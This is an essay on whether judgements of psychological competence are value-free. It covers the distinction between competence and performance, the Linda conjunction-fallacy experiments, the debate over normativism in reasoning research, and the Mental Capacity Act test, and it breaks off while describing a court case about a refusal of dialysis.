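# Whether judgements of psychological competence depend on values

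## What it means to call a mind competent, and what value-free would mean

Psychological competence is the ability to do something well with one's mind, such as reasoning, making decisions or understanding other people. Psychologists test for it, doctors and courts rule on it, and engineers now claim it for machines. Philosophers disagree about whether judgements of competence are purely factual or rest partly on values, and an ordinary hospital case shows why. Suppose a patient refuses an operation she needs. She can explain what it involves, understands that she will probably die without it, and has held to her refusal for several days. One doctor thinks this is enough to make her competent to decide. A second doctor, who heard the same answers, thinks that nobody who gives so little weight to her own life can be weighing the decision properly, and concludes that she is not competent.

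The doctors agree about her diagnosis, her memory and her grasp of the risks, so another memory test would not resolve their disagreement. The law gives them a test to apply (in England and Wales, that of the Mental Capacity Act 2005), but lawmakers also had to decide what should count as competence. The doctors may disagree about a hidden fact, such as a depression that only the second doctor suspects. Or they may disagree about what it means to decide well. In that case, the second doctor's idea of competence includes a view about the value of staying alive, and the first doctor's may include a view about the value of running one's own life.

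### Competence and performance

Both doctors infer an underlying ability from what the patient says on particular days. The usual terms for the ability and its use come from linguistics. Chomsky (1965), in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, used "competence" for a speaker's knowledge of a language and "performance" for its actual use in concrete situations. Recorded speech is full of false starts and broken rules, so the linguist has to work out from it the system of rules that the speaker has mastered. Chomsky's theory describes an ideal speaker who knows the language perfectly and is unaffected by limited memory or lapses of attention. A sentence can therefore be grammatical even if people avoid it. "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up" obeys the rules of English as fully as the version with "up" next to "called". Chomsky attributes the awkwardness of such sentences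 to factors like the limits of memory, which belong to performance.

Psychologists draw the same distinction when they test children. In a false-belief test, a child watches a doll put a marble in a basket and leave. Somebody then moves the marble to a box, and the experimenter asks where the doll will look for it. A child who understands that people can be mistaken should say the basket. But she may fail because she misunderstands the experimenter's wording, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. She may think, for instance, that the question is where the marble is now. Her performance would then understate her competence. Performance can also overstate competence, since a child who always points to the basket will pass without understanding anything about beliefs. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems for awareness, warns of both errors. *Performance vs. competence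 in human–machine comparisons*, by Firestone (2020), discusses how to tell whether a machine's odd failures reflect a missing capacity or only something superficial.

Competence here means an underlying ability to do something well or correctly, while performance is what a person, animal or system does on a given occasion. To infer competence from performance, somebody must first decide what counts as success and which obstacles to set aside. *Just aware enough* adopts Harding and Sharadin's definition for machine learning, which says that a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". Applying this definition requires the same two decisions, and nearly all the difficulty is in deciding which conditions are appropriate and what it means to succeed.

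Some obstacles are easy to set aside. To take an example from *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning*, blocking a person's view of the page does not remove the ability to read. Others are harder to set aside. *Competence and performance revised* (2025) argues that children's skill at working out what a speaker means can shape, over the years, how they come to understand minds. If so, misreading the question does not always just interfere with a finished ability, and researchers have to separate the factors that mask a competence on the day of the test from those that help to build it. Similarly, if the patient is frightened, we have to ask whether the fear is hiding her ability to decide or has taken some of it away.

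Chomsky uses "competence" as a descriptive term, not as praise. A grammar describes the rules a speaker has mastered without recommending them. Calling a patient competent to decide also gives other people a reason to leave her choice alone. It is easy to move from the technical sense to the everyday one without noticing that the word now implies a recommendation.

### Standards and thick words

A standard of correctness is the rule that decides which answers or behaviours count as successes, such as the scoring key for a written test. An evaluative commitment is a view, stated or implied, about what is good, worthwhile or correct. A clerk can mark papers with the key without having any opinion of it. The philosopher Ernest Nagel built a defence of value-free science on a similar contrast, between saying how far something meets a standard and endorsing that standard. But somebody chose the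 key, and it is fair to ask what that person thought good or correct, and why.

A thick concept both describes and evaluates. To call someone courageous is to say that she willingly faces danger and to think well of her for it. "Good" and "wrong" are thin, since they evaluate but describe very little. The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "thick concept" in 1985. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* explains that Williams held such concepts to be guided by the world, because the facts determine when they apply, and also to guide action, because they typically indicate a reason to do something. Thick concepts need not be moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* includes shrewd, imprudent, open-minded and gullible, which are all closely related to "competent". "Competent to decide" fits Williams's account fairly well, because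 facts about the patient bear on whether it applies, and if it does, the doctors have a reason not to operate.

R. M. Hare, who had drawn a similar distinction between evaluative words in 1952, would have said that a psychologist could separate the descriptive part and use it alone. He thought a speaker who does not share the disapproval in "rude" could keep only the description by saying the word in a special tone of voice or putting it in scare quotes. John McDowell argued against this, using the example of an outsider who sees no point in the sexual mores behind the word "chaste". If a neutral description settled what the word covers, the outsider could learn that description and predict how insiders would apply the word to new cases, but McDowell thought the outsider could not make those predictions.

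The same thought experiment works for "competent". Suppose a stranger is given the records of a hundred patients, with the doctors' verdicts, but has no idea why anyone would want to sort patients this way. If the stranger could sort the next hundred as the doctors do, a neutral term could replace "competent" in research without changing who falls under it. If not, an evaluation is helping to determine who counts as competent. Verdicts that depend on values in this way need not be subjective. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, McDowell's argument is against people who think that evaluations never state facts. Someone who thinks they sometimes do can accept his point and still hold that there is a fact about whether the patient is competent.

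### The value-free ideal

Science relies on some values, so "value-free" cannot mean free of all values. Epistemic values serve the search for truth. Julian Reiss and Jan Sprenger, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, call them cognitive values and include predictive accuracy, scope, explanatory power and simplicity. Fitting a curve to data, for example, requires a value judgement about how to trade simplicity against accuracy, though philosophers of science tend to regard such judgements as benign. Non-epistemic values are all the others, including moral, prudential and political ones. A judgement is value-free if it neither presupposes nor supports any non-epistemic value judgement. A psychologist's preference for the more accurate of two memory tests is therefore value-free, but marking a refusal of treatment as a wrong answer because life is precious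 is not, since it presupposes a moral value judgement.

The philosopher Helen Longino doubts that the two groups of values can be separated so neatly. She argues that preferring simple theories to ones that allow for many different kinds of thing can carry political assumptions. If she is right, the line between value-free and value-laden judgements is blurred even in physics. But not every case would be borderline, since the two doctors disagree about the worth of staying alive, which nobody counts as an epistemic value.

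The modern form of the demand for value-freedom comes largely from the sociologist Max Weber. In a 1917 essay, translated in *The Methodology of the Social Sciences*, Weber asked investigators to keep establishing facts separate from judging those facts satisfactory or unsatisfactory. On this account, social scientists choose problems for their relevance to values but solve them "non-evaluatively". Weber also held that science could not supply the evaluations, and remarked that a physician cannot demonstrate that prolonging life is desirable under all conditions. The second doctor may be right that the patient ought to want to live, but on Weber's view the doctor cannot show this through medicine.

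Weber also described how a scientist might measure correctness without judging it. A statistician who counts arithmetical errors checks the calculations against the multiplication table. For that study, the table is a convention that the people concerned learned through education. If a group considered a different method correct, the statistician would have to count its errors by that method.

Weber was much more wary of evaluative words that sound like measurements, and one of his main examples was "adapted". One observer takes the numbers and material success of the Mormon settlers around Salt Lake as proof that they were superior to the few Indians who lived there before them. Another dislikes what was sacrificed for that success and prefers the desert and the older life. Weber held that no science can argue either observer out of their view, and that calling one group "better adapted"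 only obscures the value judgement. A term like "competent" is open to the same suspicion, at least until someone defines it for a given test.

Reiss and Sprenger distinguish the aim of value-freedom from the claim that it can be achieved. The value-free ideal is that scientists should minimise the influence of non-epistemic values on how they assess evidence and theories. The value-neutrality thesis is that scientists can, at least in principle, do this work without making non-epistemic value judgements. The ideal may be worth pursuing even if nobody fully meets it.

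### Three claims about values

Someone who says that judgements of competence depend on values may mean any of these:

- Values lead people to study an ability.
- Values fix what the ability is.
- Values decide what a study of the ability finds.

Hardly anyone disputes that values lead people to study an ability. Hospitals want research on how patients decide because they care about patients and want to avoid lawsuits. Weber accepted this point, and Hoyningen-Huene (2023), in *Objectivity, Value-Free Science, and Inductive Risk*, makes it part of the value-free ideal. On his account, the ideal bars non-scientific values from the assessment of evidence but allows them in the choice of topic. A chemist who studies a poison out of hatred for poisoners can still get its melting point right. So although people test for competence only because it matters to them, this does not settle the dispute,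 which concerns the other two claims.

Suppose that deciding well includes giving one's own survival some minimum weight. Then values determine what the ability is, because nobody can define it without taking a view of what survival is worth. Anna Alexandrova calls an empirical claim with a value judgement inside one of its definitions a "mixed claim". The findings might still be solid. Once the definition is set, whether a patient meets it depends on the patient, and two researchers with opposite views about refusing treatment could use it and get the same count. Conversely, reaction time has a neutral definition, but a researcher who badly wants a result can still fudge the measurements.

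Values can decide what a study finds if researchers fudge the results, which nobody defends. In 1953, Richard Rudner described a more respectable way for values to play a part. He argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge how bad it would be to be wrong. Heather Douglas later extended the argument to the handling of data. In experiments on rats exposed to dioxin, experts disagreed about which tissue samples were cancerous, and whoever classified the doubtful ones had to weigh the harm of underestimating the danger. Someone judging a patient's competence from an interview may also have to interpret doubtful passages.

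One reply to Rudner, from Richard Jeffrey, is that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all; they can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. Douglas's rat example poses a problem for this reply, because somebody has to classify the samples before there is a probability to report. Hoyningen-Huene concedes more to Rudner but sees no harm in it, because worry about serious mistakes raises the standard that evidence must meet. Both replies concern what a study finds, so neither makes a definition neutral if it already includes a judgement about the worth of survival. A report that a patient has an 80 per cent chance of meeting such a definition would still depend on that judgement.

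### Four points of entry

Non-epistemic values can enter a test of competence through the choice of abilities, the scoring key, the pass mark, or the use made of the result. Reasoning experiments, intelligence tests and AI benchmarks have little else in common, but they all involve most of these choices, so one can compare them choice by choice.

An assessor first has to decide whether to examine the patient's memory, her understanding of the risks, how she weighs them, or how steadily she holds to her decision. This is as harmless as choosing a topic if the assessor claims only to have tested memory, or only understanding. But if the assessor goes on to say that the chosen abilities together *are* competence to decide, that choice defines competence.

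The assessor then marks the answers against the scoring key. Medical evidence determines the right answer when the question is how likely the patient is to die without the operation. It is much less clear what would determine the right answer when the question is whether she has given that likelihood enough weight, and this is where the two doctors disagree.

Most abilities come in degrees, but the verdict on the patient has to be yes or no, so somebody must set a threshold. Some people who could decide perfectly well lose the right to refuse treatment if it is high, and some die of choices they were in no state to make if it is low. This resembles Rudner's argument, but the doctors face two separate thresholds, one for how much ability the patient needs and one for how sure they must be that she has it. Jeffrey's advice helps a researcher, who can report a score with its margin of error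 and stop there, but the doctors have to decide whether to operate.

The hospital may then use the result to override her refusal, give her another week and someone to talk to, or merely enter her score in a study. Reiss and Sprenger say that values clearly play a part in applying research, but a use chosen after the test does not change the score. If a hospital instead commissions a test in order to have grounds for overriding refusals, the abilities tested, the scoring key and the pass mark will probably be chosen to suit that purpose.

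## Reasoning experiments and the choice of the correct answer

Psychologists have argued since the 1980s about whether the participants in some of the best-known reasoning experiments made a mistake, and a few think the field should stop marking answers. Researchers usually mark the answers against logic or probability theory, which seem the safest standards because a person's politics or religion has no bearing on whether a proof is valid.

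### The Linda problem

The most famous of these experiments concerns a fictitious woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She has a degree in philosophy, and in her student days she worried about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave a sketch like this to 142 undergraduates and asked which of two statements was more probable:

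- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

They found that 85 per cent chose the feminist bank teller. This breaks the conjunction rule of probability theory, P(A and B) ≤ P(A), which means that two things cannot be more likely to be true together than either is on its own. If 10 out of 100 women who fit the sketch are bank tellers, and 8 of those 10 are feminists, the probability that Linda is a bank teller is 0.10 and the probability that she is a feminist bank teller is 0.08. If all 10 are feminists, the two probabilities are equal. Feminist bank tellers cannot outnumber bank tellers, because they are all bank tellers.

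Tversky and Kahneman think that people judge how probable something is by how well it fits a stereotype. Linda is nothing like a typical bank teller and very like a typical feminist, so adding "feminist" to "bank teller" improves the fit but lowers the probability. When they told people only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the rule.

They had expected people to notice the rule once the two statements stood side by side. When most did not, they tried what they call "increasingly desperate manipulations":

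| Task | Participants | Share who broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Say which statement is more probable | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate how probable each statement is, from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate them after the words "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" follow "bank teller" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on, for a prize of $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
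| Rate how probable each statement is, from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students who had taken statistics courses | 36% |

Wording mattered even more in a question about a health survey. When the researchers asked what percentage of the men surveyed had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were over 55, 65 per cent of participants gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25 per cent did so. The share dropped to 11 per cent among participants who first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

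It is hard to say which of these figures measures competence. Someone who gets the problem wrong when it uses percentages, but right when it uses a count of men, seems to understand the rule but to have missed that it applied to the percentages. The researchers designed the problems to produce errors, so the figures do not show how often people break the rule in daily life.

### What the participants took the question to be

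A participant could apply the conjunction rule without reading the sketch of Linda. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The ‘Conjunction Fallacy’ Revisited*, think this leads people away from the rule. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that listeners expect whatever a speaker tells them to be relevant. A participant with this expectation will look for a sense of "probable" that makes the sketch relevant, and the word has several in ordinary language, such as "plausible" and "credible". In those senses it is reasonable to prefer "feminist bank teller", because the sketch supports the "feminist" part and gives no support to "bank teller" alone.

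To find out what people understood, Hertwig and Gigerenzer had 18 students in Munich solve the problem and then explain the word "probability" as if to a foreigner who did not know it. Fifteen of the students broke the rule, and 12 of those 15 gave no mathematical explanation of the word. In another experiment, some participants first judged how typical Linda was of a bank teller or a feminist. This gave them a use for the sketch, so they no longer needed to find one when they reached the question about probability. In this group, 59 per cent broke the rule, compared with 88 per cent of those who went straight to the question about probability. Among participants who thought aloud as they worked, the figures were 27 and 82 per cent.

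None of 20 students broke the conjunction rule when asked how many of 200 women were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. In the studies Hertwig and Gigerenzer reviewed, the median violation rate was 87 per cent when people ranked probabilities and 17 per cent when they estimated frequencies. They attribute a little under half of this gap to the difference between ranking and estimating, and most of the rest to the word "probability".

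Tversky and Kahneman had foreseen objections of this kind. In one study, doctors ranked symptoms by how likely a patient with a blood clot in the lung was to have them. They usually ranked a pair of symptoms, one typical and one rare, as more likely than the rare symptom alone. When asked whether they had taken the rare symptom to mean that the patient had no other symptoms, 60 of the 62 doctors who answered said that they had not.

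Another task did not use the word "probability". Students could win $25 if a sequence they had chosen turned up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence cannot turn up unless the shorter one does, yet 65 per cent of those who played for real money bet on the longer one, apparently because it had a larger share of green. Misunderstanding the word "probability" cannot explain this result, though it may still explain much of the Linda result.

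Someone could also mark the original 142 answers by a different standard. Tversky and Kahneman mention that "feminist bank teller" is a legitimate answer to the question "What do you think Linda is up to these days?" It is more informative than "bank teller", at an acceptable risk of being false. By that standard, the 85 per cent who chose it gave the better answer. To report an error rate, an experimenter therefore has to decide which question the participants were answering and which rule determines the right answer.

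Paraphrases and thinking aloud can show how participants understood the question, but not whether the conjunction rule is correct. Hertwig and Gigerenzer point out that some statisticians apply probability only to repeated events. On this view, the statement that one particular woman is a bank teller has no probability, so participants could not have judged it incorrectly. But Tversky and Kahneman note that the conjunction rule also holds in several non-standard theories of probability, so anyone who grants that the question was about probability has little basis for rejecting the rule.

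They also tried to use the word "fallacy" without passing judgement. They called a judgement a fallacy if most people who make it would accept, after a suitable explanation, that they had made a real conceptual mistake and should have known better. This is a prediction about how people will react, and it came true for a group of 24 doctors, most of whom seemed surprised and dismayed when they learned what they had done. The prediction fits less well with the student who accepted the rule and then said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

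### Whether competence can be irrational

On that definition, whether people made a mistake depends on their own considered verdict. In *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen had already used considered verdicts to argue for a much bolder conclusion, that no experiment could show people's underlying competence at reasoning to be faulty.

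Cohen began by asking where rules of reasoning get their authority. Nobody can check a rule of logic without reasoning, so we test it against particular inferences that seem good or bad to us. We give up a rule if it permits too many inferences we cannot accept, and we give up our judgement of an inference if it conflicts with a rule we are unwilling to lose. Philosophers call the point at which rules and judgements agree "reflective equilibrium". Cohen then argued that psychologists have to work out people's competence from the same intuitions, much as a linguist works out a grammar from speakers' judgements about sentences. If one process determines both the norms and the competence, they cannot diverge. On this view, when people seem to reason badly, either their performance has fallen short of their competence or the experimenter has judged them by the wrong rule.

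The Linda results partly fit this picture. Most people accept the conjunction rule when someone states it abstractly, so Cohen could say that the rule belongs to their competence and that the sketch interferes with applying it. However, Tversky and Kahneman also showed 58 students two arguments, one from the rule and one from Linda's resemblance to a feminist, and 65 per cent found the argument from resemblance more convincing. That is a considered judgement of a sort, and it favours the fallacy. The statistician Dennis Lindley had told Tversky and Kahneman that every incoherent person has a coherent one inside, trying to get out, but they suspected that "incoherence is more than skin deep".

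Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had raised a difficulty for this kind of view in 1980. Some gamblers believe that black is due after a long run of red, and they may keep believing it however long they reflect. If their reflective equilibrium contains that rule, Cohen seems to have to call it correct for them. He could count only the reflections of people who know some statistics, but then the norm would no longer come from the gamblers' own competence and could diverge from it after all.

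In *Rationality and reflective equilibrium* (1994), Edward Stein found the argument appealing at first but went on to criticise it. Whether the argument succeeds depends largely on what people may take into account while they reflect. A theory of someone's competence describes the rules she has mastered. When we ask which rules are correct, we can also use mathematics and evidence about which methods lead to true beliefs, even if she knows nothing about them.

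The comparison with grammar has a weakness too. A construction that all English speakers accept is correct English, but a probability judgement can be wrong even if everyone shares it, as a bet on Linda shows. Suppose that Ann gives "bank teller" a probability of 0.1 and "feminist bank teller" a probability of 0.3. By her probabilities, $1 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $10 if Linda is a bank teller, and $3 is a fair price for one that pays $10 if Linda is a feminist bank teller. A bookmaker sells Ann the $3 ticket and buys the $1 ticket from her, which leaves her $2 down. If Linda turns out to be a feminist bank teller, Ann collects $10 and pays out $10. If Linda is a bank teller but not a feminist, Ann pays out $10 and collects nothing. Otherwise neither ticket pays. Ann loses at least $2 in every case, and she would lose it even if everyone shared her intuitions. Philosophers call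 such a set of bets a Dutch book, and in *Normativity, interpretation, and Bayesian models*, Oaksford (2014) relies on it to defend probability theory as a norm.

### The case against marking answers

Cohen wanted to protect ordinary reasoners from unfair marking, whereas the psychologists Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans would prefer researchers to stop marking people's reasoning as right or wrong. In *Subtracting “ought” from “is”*, Elqayam and Evans (2011) define normativism as the view that human thinking reflects a system of norms and that psychologists should judge it by those norms. They defend descriptivism, on which psychologists describe how people think without evaluating it. They accept conditional advice, such as "if you want to avoid bets that you are bound to lose, follow the laws of probability", but object when psychologists drop the condition and treat those laws as simply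 the right way to think.

Their main argument concerns tasks for which two norms compete. Peter Wason's selection task, from the 1960s, is a good example. Participants see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must say which cards they would turn over to test the rule that a card with an A has a 4 on the back. By the standard of logic, they should turn over the A and the 7, since only those cards could reveal an A without a 4. Many people choose the A and the 4 instead. In 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that this is a sensible choice for someone who wants to learn as much as possible from each card, provided As and 4s are rare.

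If an experiment confirms that people choose the A and the 4, the result counts against the theory that they follow logic here and in favour of the theory that they look for information. It does not show which they ought to do. Concluding that the information norm is correct because people follow it derives an "ought" from an "is", a step that philosophers have disputed since Hume. Evidence can help to decide between descriptive theories but not between norms, which Elqayam and Evans call the arbitration problem.

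Some psychologists describe human judgement with the mathematics of quantum probability, which apparently predicts the conjunction fallacy. They argue that it fits people's answers better than ordinary probability theory in a variety of tasks. Oaksford replies that, however well quantum probability fits, it has no justification as a norm, because people who followed it might lose money as Ann does. He rejects the whole case against normativism, but he chooses between these two norms by argument, without counting anyone's answers.

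Elqayam and Evans want psychologists to keep norms apart from theories of competence, as linguists do. A linguist who finds that English speakers regularly split infinitives will include this in a description of English, and that description is compatible with a schoolteacher's view that they should not. Elqayam and Evans accuse two research programmes of confusing norms with theories of competence. Oaksford and Chater's rational analysis explains behaviour as a good solution to a problem that people face, while Keith Stanovich and Richard West's work on individual differences gives weight to how the more able participants answer. When participants rated the two statements about Linda, 82 per cent of the undergraduates broke the rule but only 36 per cent of the graduate students did. These figures show only that people who have studied statistics answer differently. To argue that the rule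 is right because the better reasoners follow it, we would already need to know that the graduate students were the better reasoners.

Elqayam and Evans think that marking also distorts research, by leading psychologists to concentrate on untrained participants and unfamiliar problems and to neglect philosophically interesting puzzles that have no agreed answer. A paradox like "this sentence is false" makes a poor test item if logicians disagree about how to mark it. The complaint about untrained participants may be unfair. The philosopher Jonathan Weinberg replied that few people have training in logic, so studies of those who do might not generalise, and that psychologists have long studied experts as well.

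Their complaint about how psychologists infer mental processes is better supported. Many researchers distinguish quick, intuitive thinking from slower, analytic thinking. Experiments from Valerie Thompson's laboratory give reason to doubt that correct answers come from analysis and wrong ones from intuition. Participants gave a quick answer, said how right it felt, and then took as long as they liked over a final answer. The feeling of rightness predicted how long they went on thinking, but it did not reliably predict whether their final answer was correct. In several of the experiments, people who changed their minds were often as likely to abandon a correct answer as a wrong one.

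Elqayam and Evans recommend instead describing what the mind works out without claiming that it does so well. They apply this to sentences with "if". On the theory they favour, people judge "if it rains, they will cancel the match" by supposing that it rains and then asking how likely a cancellation seems. A psychologist can test whether people do this without taking a view on whether they should.

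### Whether psychologists can do without norms

*Just the facts, and only the facts, about human rationality?* (2011), one of the commentaries on their article, disputes that a theory of competence can be this neutral, because reasoning is a competence and the concept of competence is normative. Chomsky's purely descriptive use of "competence" suggests a way to avoid this objection. But psychologists also have to distinguish reasoning from daydreaming, and it is hard to see how they could do that without some idea of one thought being a reason for another.

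In *Neurath’s ship*, Waldmann makes a similar argument. When a scientist assigns people to experimental groups at random, we explain this by citing the rules of good experimental method, because we assume that the scientist wants correct beliefs. We would also say that someone believes A causes B only if we supposed that she took it to be true. Waldmann infers that norms partly constitute any theory of rational thought, though he warns against assuming that people follow a particular norm in full. He recommends starting from one and discarding whatever the evidence does not support, even if the result is a caricature of the original. His argument is persuasive about the people under study, who do try to get things right, but it gives less support to the claim that the psychologist must share their standards.

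Some tasks also have only one defensible answer. In a 1973 experiment, people heard a list of 19 famous men and 20 less famous women, and most judged that there were more men. No other norm would make that answer correct. Children begin to solve certain simple problems about chance at around five and improve afterwards, but researchers can't call the change an improvement without a standard for the answers.

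An example from the economist Ken Binmore is harder still for a descriptivist. If you ask people to choose quickly between 96 × 69 cents and 87 × 78 cents, most take 96 × 69. The products are 6,624 and 6,786 cents, so they give up $1.62, and they soon change their minds when someone shows them the figures. A descriptivist can record the choice, the mental shortcut behind it and the change of mind. But the change was a correction, and describing it merely as a second, different choice would leave out why people made it.

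A descriptivist can reply that 6,786 is in fact more than 6,624, that these people in fact wanted the larger sum, and that their false belief therefore cost them money. None of this mentions how they ought to think. The example also doesn't solve the arbitration problem, because nobody discovered the products by polling participants. But it does count against Elqayam and Evans's broader conclusion that theories of thinking would be better off without normative considerations, because a theory of this choice has to include the right answer to explain why people abandon the wrong one.

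When Tversky and Kahneman showed students the correct argument about the coloured die, 76 per cent accepted it. Only 35 per cent preferred the corresponding argument about Linda.

In *The “is-ought fallacy” fallacy*, Oaksford and Chater (2011) defended rational analysis on different grounds. They agreed that facts about the world cannot determine how anyone ought to think, but maintained that rational analysis derives no "ought" because it seeks to explain how people do reason. The researcher works out the best strategy for a given goal and environment, compares it with what people do, and revises the account if the two differ. A biologist can explain a bird's foraging in much the same way without recommending it to anyone. In their response to the commentaries, Elqayam and Evans accepted rational analysis on these terms, but wondered why its defenders had then written so much about good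 and bad reasoning. They thought that a real norm would not be revised to fit data in this way. They could not imagine, for example, a strict religious sect revising its ban on premarital sex because many of its young members ignored it.

Oaksford's 2014 article gives some support to their suspicion. He argues that psychologists should prefer whichever theory makes the most rational sense of what participants do. He thinks this follows from Donald Davidson's view that we cannot work out what other people believe unless we assume they share our norms of reasoning. He also cites experiments in which participants judged how far an argument should convince somebody else, and their answers came close to those of probability theory. He concludes that there are good grounds to regard probability theory as a universal evaluative norm. That is a claim about how people ought to think, so the defence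 he and Chater gave in 2011 does not cover it. If Elqayam and Evans are right about arbitration, the experiments cannot establish it either.

Other psychologists have looked for a middle position. Nickerson (2011), in *Norms, goals, and the study of thinking*, finds the case for descriptive theories compelling but thinks that norms also help researchers to study and understand thinking. Stupple and Ball (2014), in *The intersection between Descriptivism and Meliorism in reasoning research*, defend "soft normativism", which lets researchers evaluate answers as well as describe how people reach them, so long as they watch for the biases that evaluation can cause. This works well for the choice between sums of money, where an obvious mistake prompts the researcher to look for the shortcut behind it. It helps less with the selection task, because the researcher still has to decide which norm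 to apply.

### Whether these norms are values in the disputed sense

Weinberg largely accepts caution about moving from "is" to "ought", but he thinks it may be impossible to remove evaluation from psychology. He notes that Elqayam and Evans themselves approve of well-calibrated beliefs, meaning beliefs held with a confidence that matches how often they turn out to be true. Approving of calibration is a way of evaluating thinking, but the value involved is epistemic, because calibration serves the search for truth. The report that 85 per cent of students broke the conjunction rule can therefore be evaluative and still value-free in the sense that matters here.

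This holds only if the rule has an epistemic justification. The Dutch book does not obviously supply one, since it appeals to Ann's wish to keep her money, which is a prudential value. Oaksford mentions another justification, based on accuracy. We can score each of Ann's probabilities by the square of its distance from the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, so that a lower total is better. If Linda is not a bank teller, Ann's 0.1 and 0.3 give a total of 0.10. If she had assigned 0.2 to both statements, which the rule allows, her total would have been 0.08. If Linda is a bank teller but not a feminist, the totals are 0.90 and 0.68, and if she is both, they are 1.30 and 1.28. Ann could have been closer to the truth whatever the facts about Linda, so she has a reason to obey the rule even if she cares only about accuracy.

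Other values can enter when people draw larger conclusions from the error rate. Hertwig and Gigerenzer quote Stich's worry that the same failing might distort people's judgements about nuclear reactor accidents, and Stephen Jay Gould's conclusion that the human mind is simply not made for probability. They themselves regard a listener who infers what a speaker probably wants to know as intelligent. An employer might reasonably prefer such a listener at the front desk and a strict follower of the conjunction rule in the reactor's control room. Anyone who calls one of them the better reasoner in general has to weigh those uses against each other, and accuracy alone does not determine how much each use should count.

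In the hospital, too, the rules of probability can show that a patient's beliefs are inconsistent, but they do not determine how much she ought to mind dying. If the patient thinks she is more likely to die of an infection after the operation than to die after it from any cause, she has broken the conjunction rule, and both doctors can recognise the error whatever they think of her refusal.

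## Decisions about medical treatment and the legal test of mental capacity

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the two doctors would have to decide whether their patient has mental capacity, the legally recognised ability to make a particular decision for oneself. This is a narrower question than whether her refusal makes sense. An adult with capacity may refuse any treatment, even one that would save her life. If she lacks it, other people decide for her in her best interests. *Capacity in vacuo* (Spencer, Wilson and colleagues, 2017) cites studies estimating that around 40 per cent of general medical inpatients and 60 per cent of psychiatric inpatients lack capacity.

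### The legal test and its American counterpart

A person lacks capacity in English law if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable to do any one of these:

- understand the information relevant to the decision
- retain that information
- use or weigh it as part of making the decision
- communicate the decision

The information relevant to a decision includes the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or of not deciding. Judges usually consider the four abilities before the impairment, because the inability has to exist "because of" the impairment. A diagnosis alone therefore doesn't prove that someone lacks capacity. Capacity is also specific to a particular decision at a particular time, so someone may be able to decide about an operation but not about selling her house.

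Three more rules favour the patient. Everyone must assume that she has capacity until somebody shows that she probably does not. They must take all practicable steps to help her decide. They may not treat her as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise. If she has no impairment, she does not need good reasons. In a case from the 1990s, Lord Donaldson held that a patient's reasons could be "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". The second doctor therefore cannot conclude from the refusal alone that she lacks capacity. He would have to show that something is wrong with her mind or brain, and that it stops her from weighing her own life in the decision.

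Doctors in the United States mostly use the four-abilities model of Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum, which requires understanding, appreciation, reasoning and the communication of a choice. Appreciation means applying the information to oneself. A man who can recite the dangers of gangrene but thinks they could never happen to him understands them without appreciating them. Grisso and Appelbaum's interview tool, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), has a scale for each ability. The interviewer tells the patient about her disorder and the proposed treatment, then asks about both and rates her answers. *Assisted dying requests from people in detention* says this takes 20 to 25 minutes.

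### The case that the test is neutral

The Act's official explanatory notes call the test "functional" because it concerns the decision-making process itself. An assessor should be able to find that a patient never took in the risks without having a view about whether she ought to accept them, just as one can establish that a jury never heard a key witness without having a view about the defendant's guilt. In 2014 the judge Peter Jackson warned that inferring incapacity from a refusal of medical advice would allow "the tail of welfare to wag the dog of capacity".

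Trained assessors also agree closely with one another. In *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment*, three psychiatrists rated each of 39 inpatients. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.96 for expressing a choice to 1 for appreciation. *Functional mental capacity, treatment as usual and time*, a study of patients in secure hospitals, reports agreement above 0.946.

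Many cases leave little to argue about. Banner and Szmukler (2013), in *‘Radical Interpretation’ and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, describe a study of recently admitted psychiatric inpatients who lacked capacity. Sixty per cent of them clearly did not understand the treatment, could not retain the information for long enough or could not make a choice. An assessor can recognise that a patient has forgotten the question without having an opinion about the value of life.

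I think that last point is the best evidence for neutrality. Agreement among raters is weaker evidence, because raters who share a scoring key will agree whatever the key contains. The secure-hospital psychiatrists also interviewed patients jointly, so they were rating the same answers. Agreement is much lower in the disputes that reach court. *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice* (Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier study of 40 such disputes. Experts or other professionals disagreed with one another in 15 of them, and in four more the judge departed from the experts' consensus.

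### A woman who refused dialysis

In *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* (2015), Mr Justice MacDonald ruled on one of these hard cases. C was a woman of about 50 who, according to her daughters, had always lived for looks, money and what she called her "sparkly" lifestyle. Within a year she had treatment for breast cancer, separated from her partner, and lost her business and her home. In September 2015 she took 60 paracetamol tablets with champagne. She survived, but her kidneys failed, and she needed dialysis for four hours three times a week. One of her doctors put the chance that her kidneys would recover at 85 to 95 per cent, though he thought recovery unlikely if it had not happened within three months. Without dialysis she would probably die within five to ten days. She refused it, and her two elder daughters supported her.

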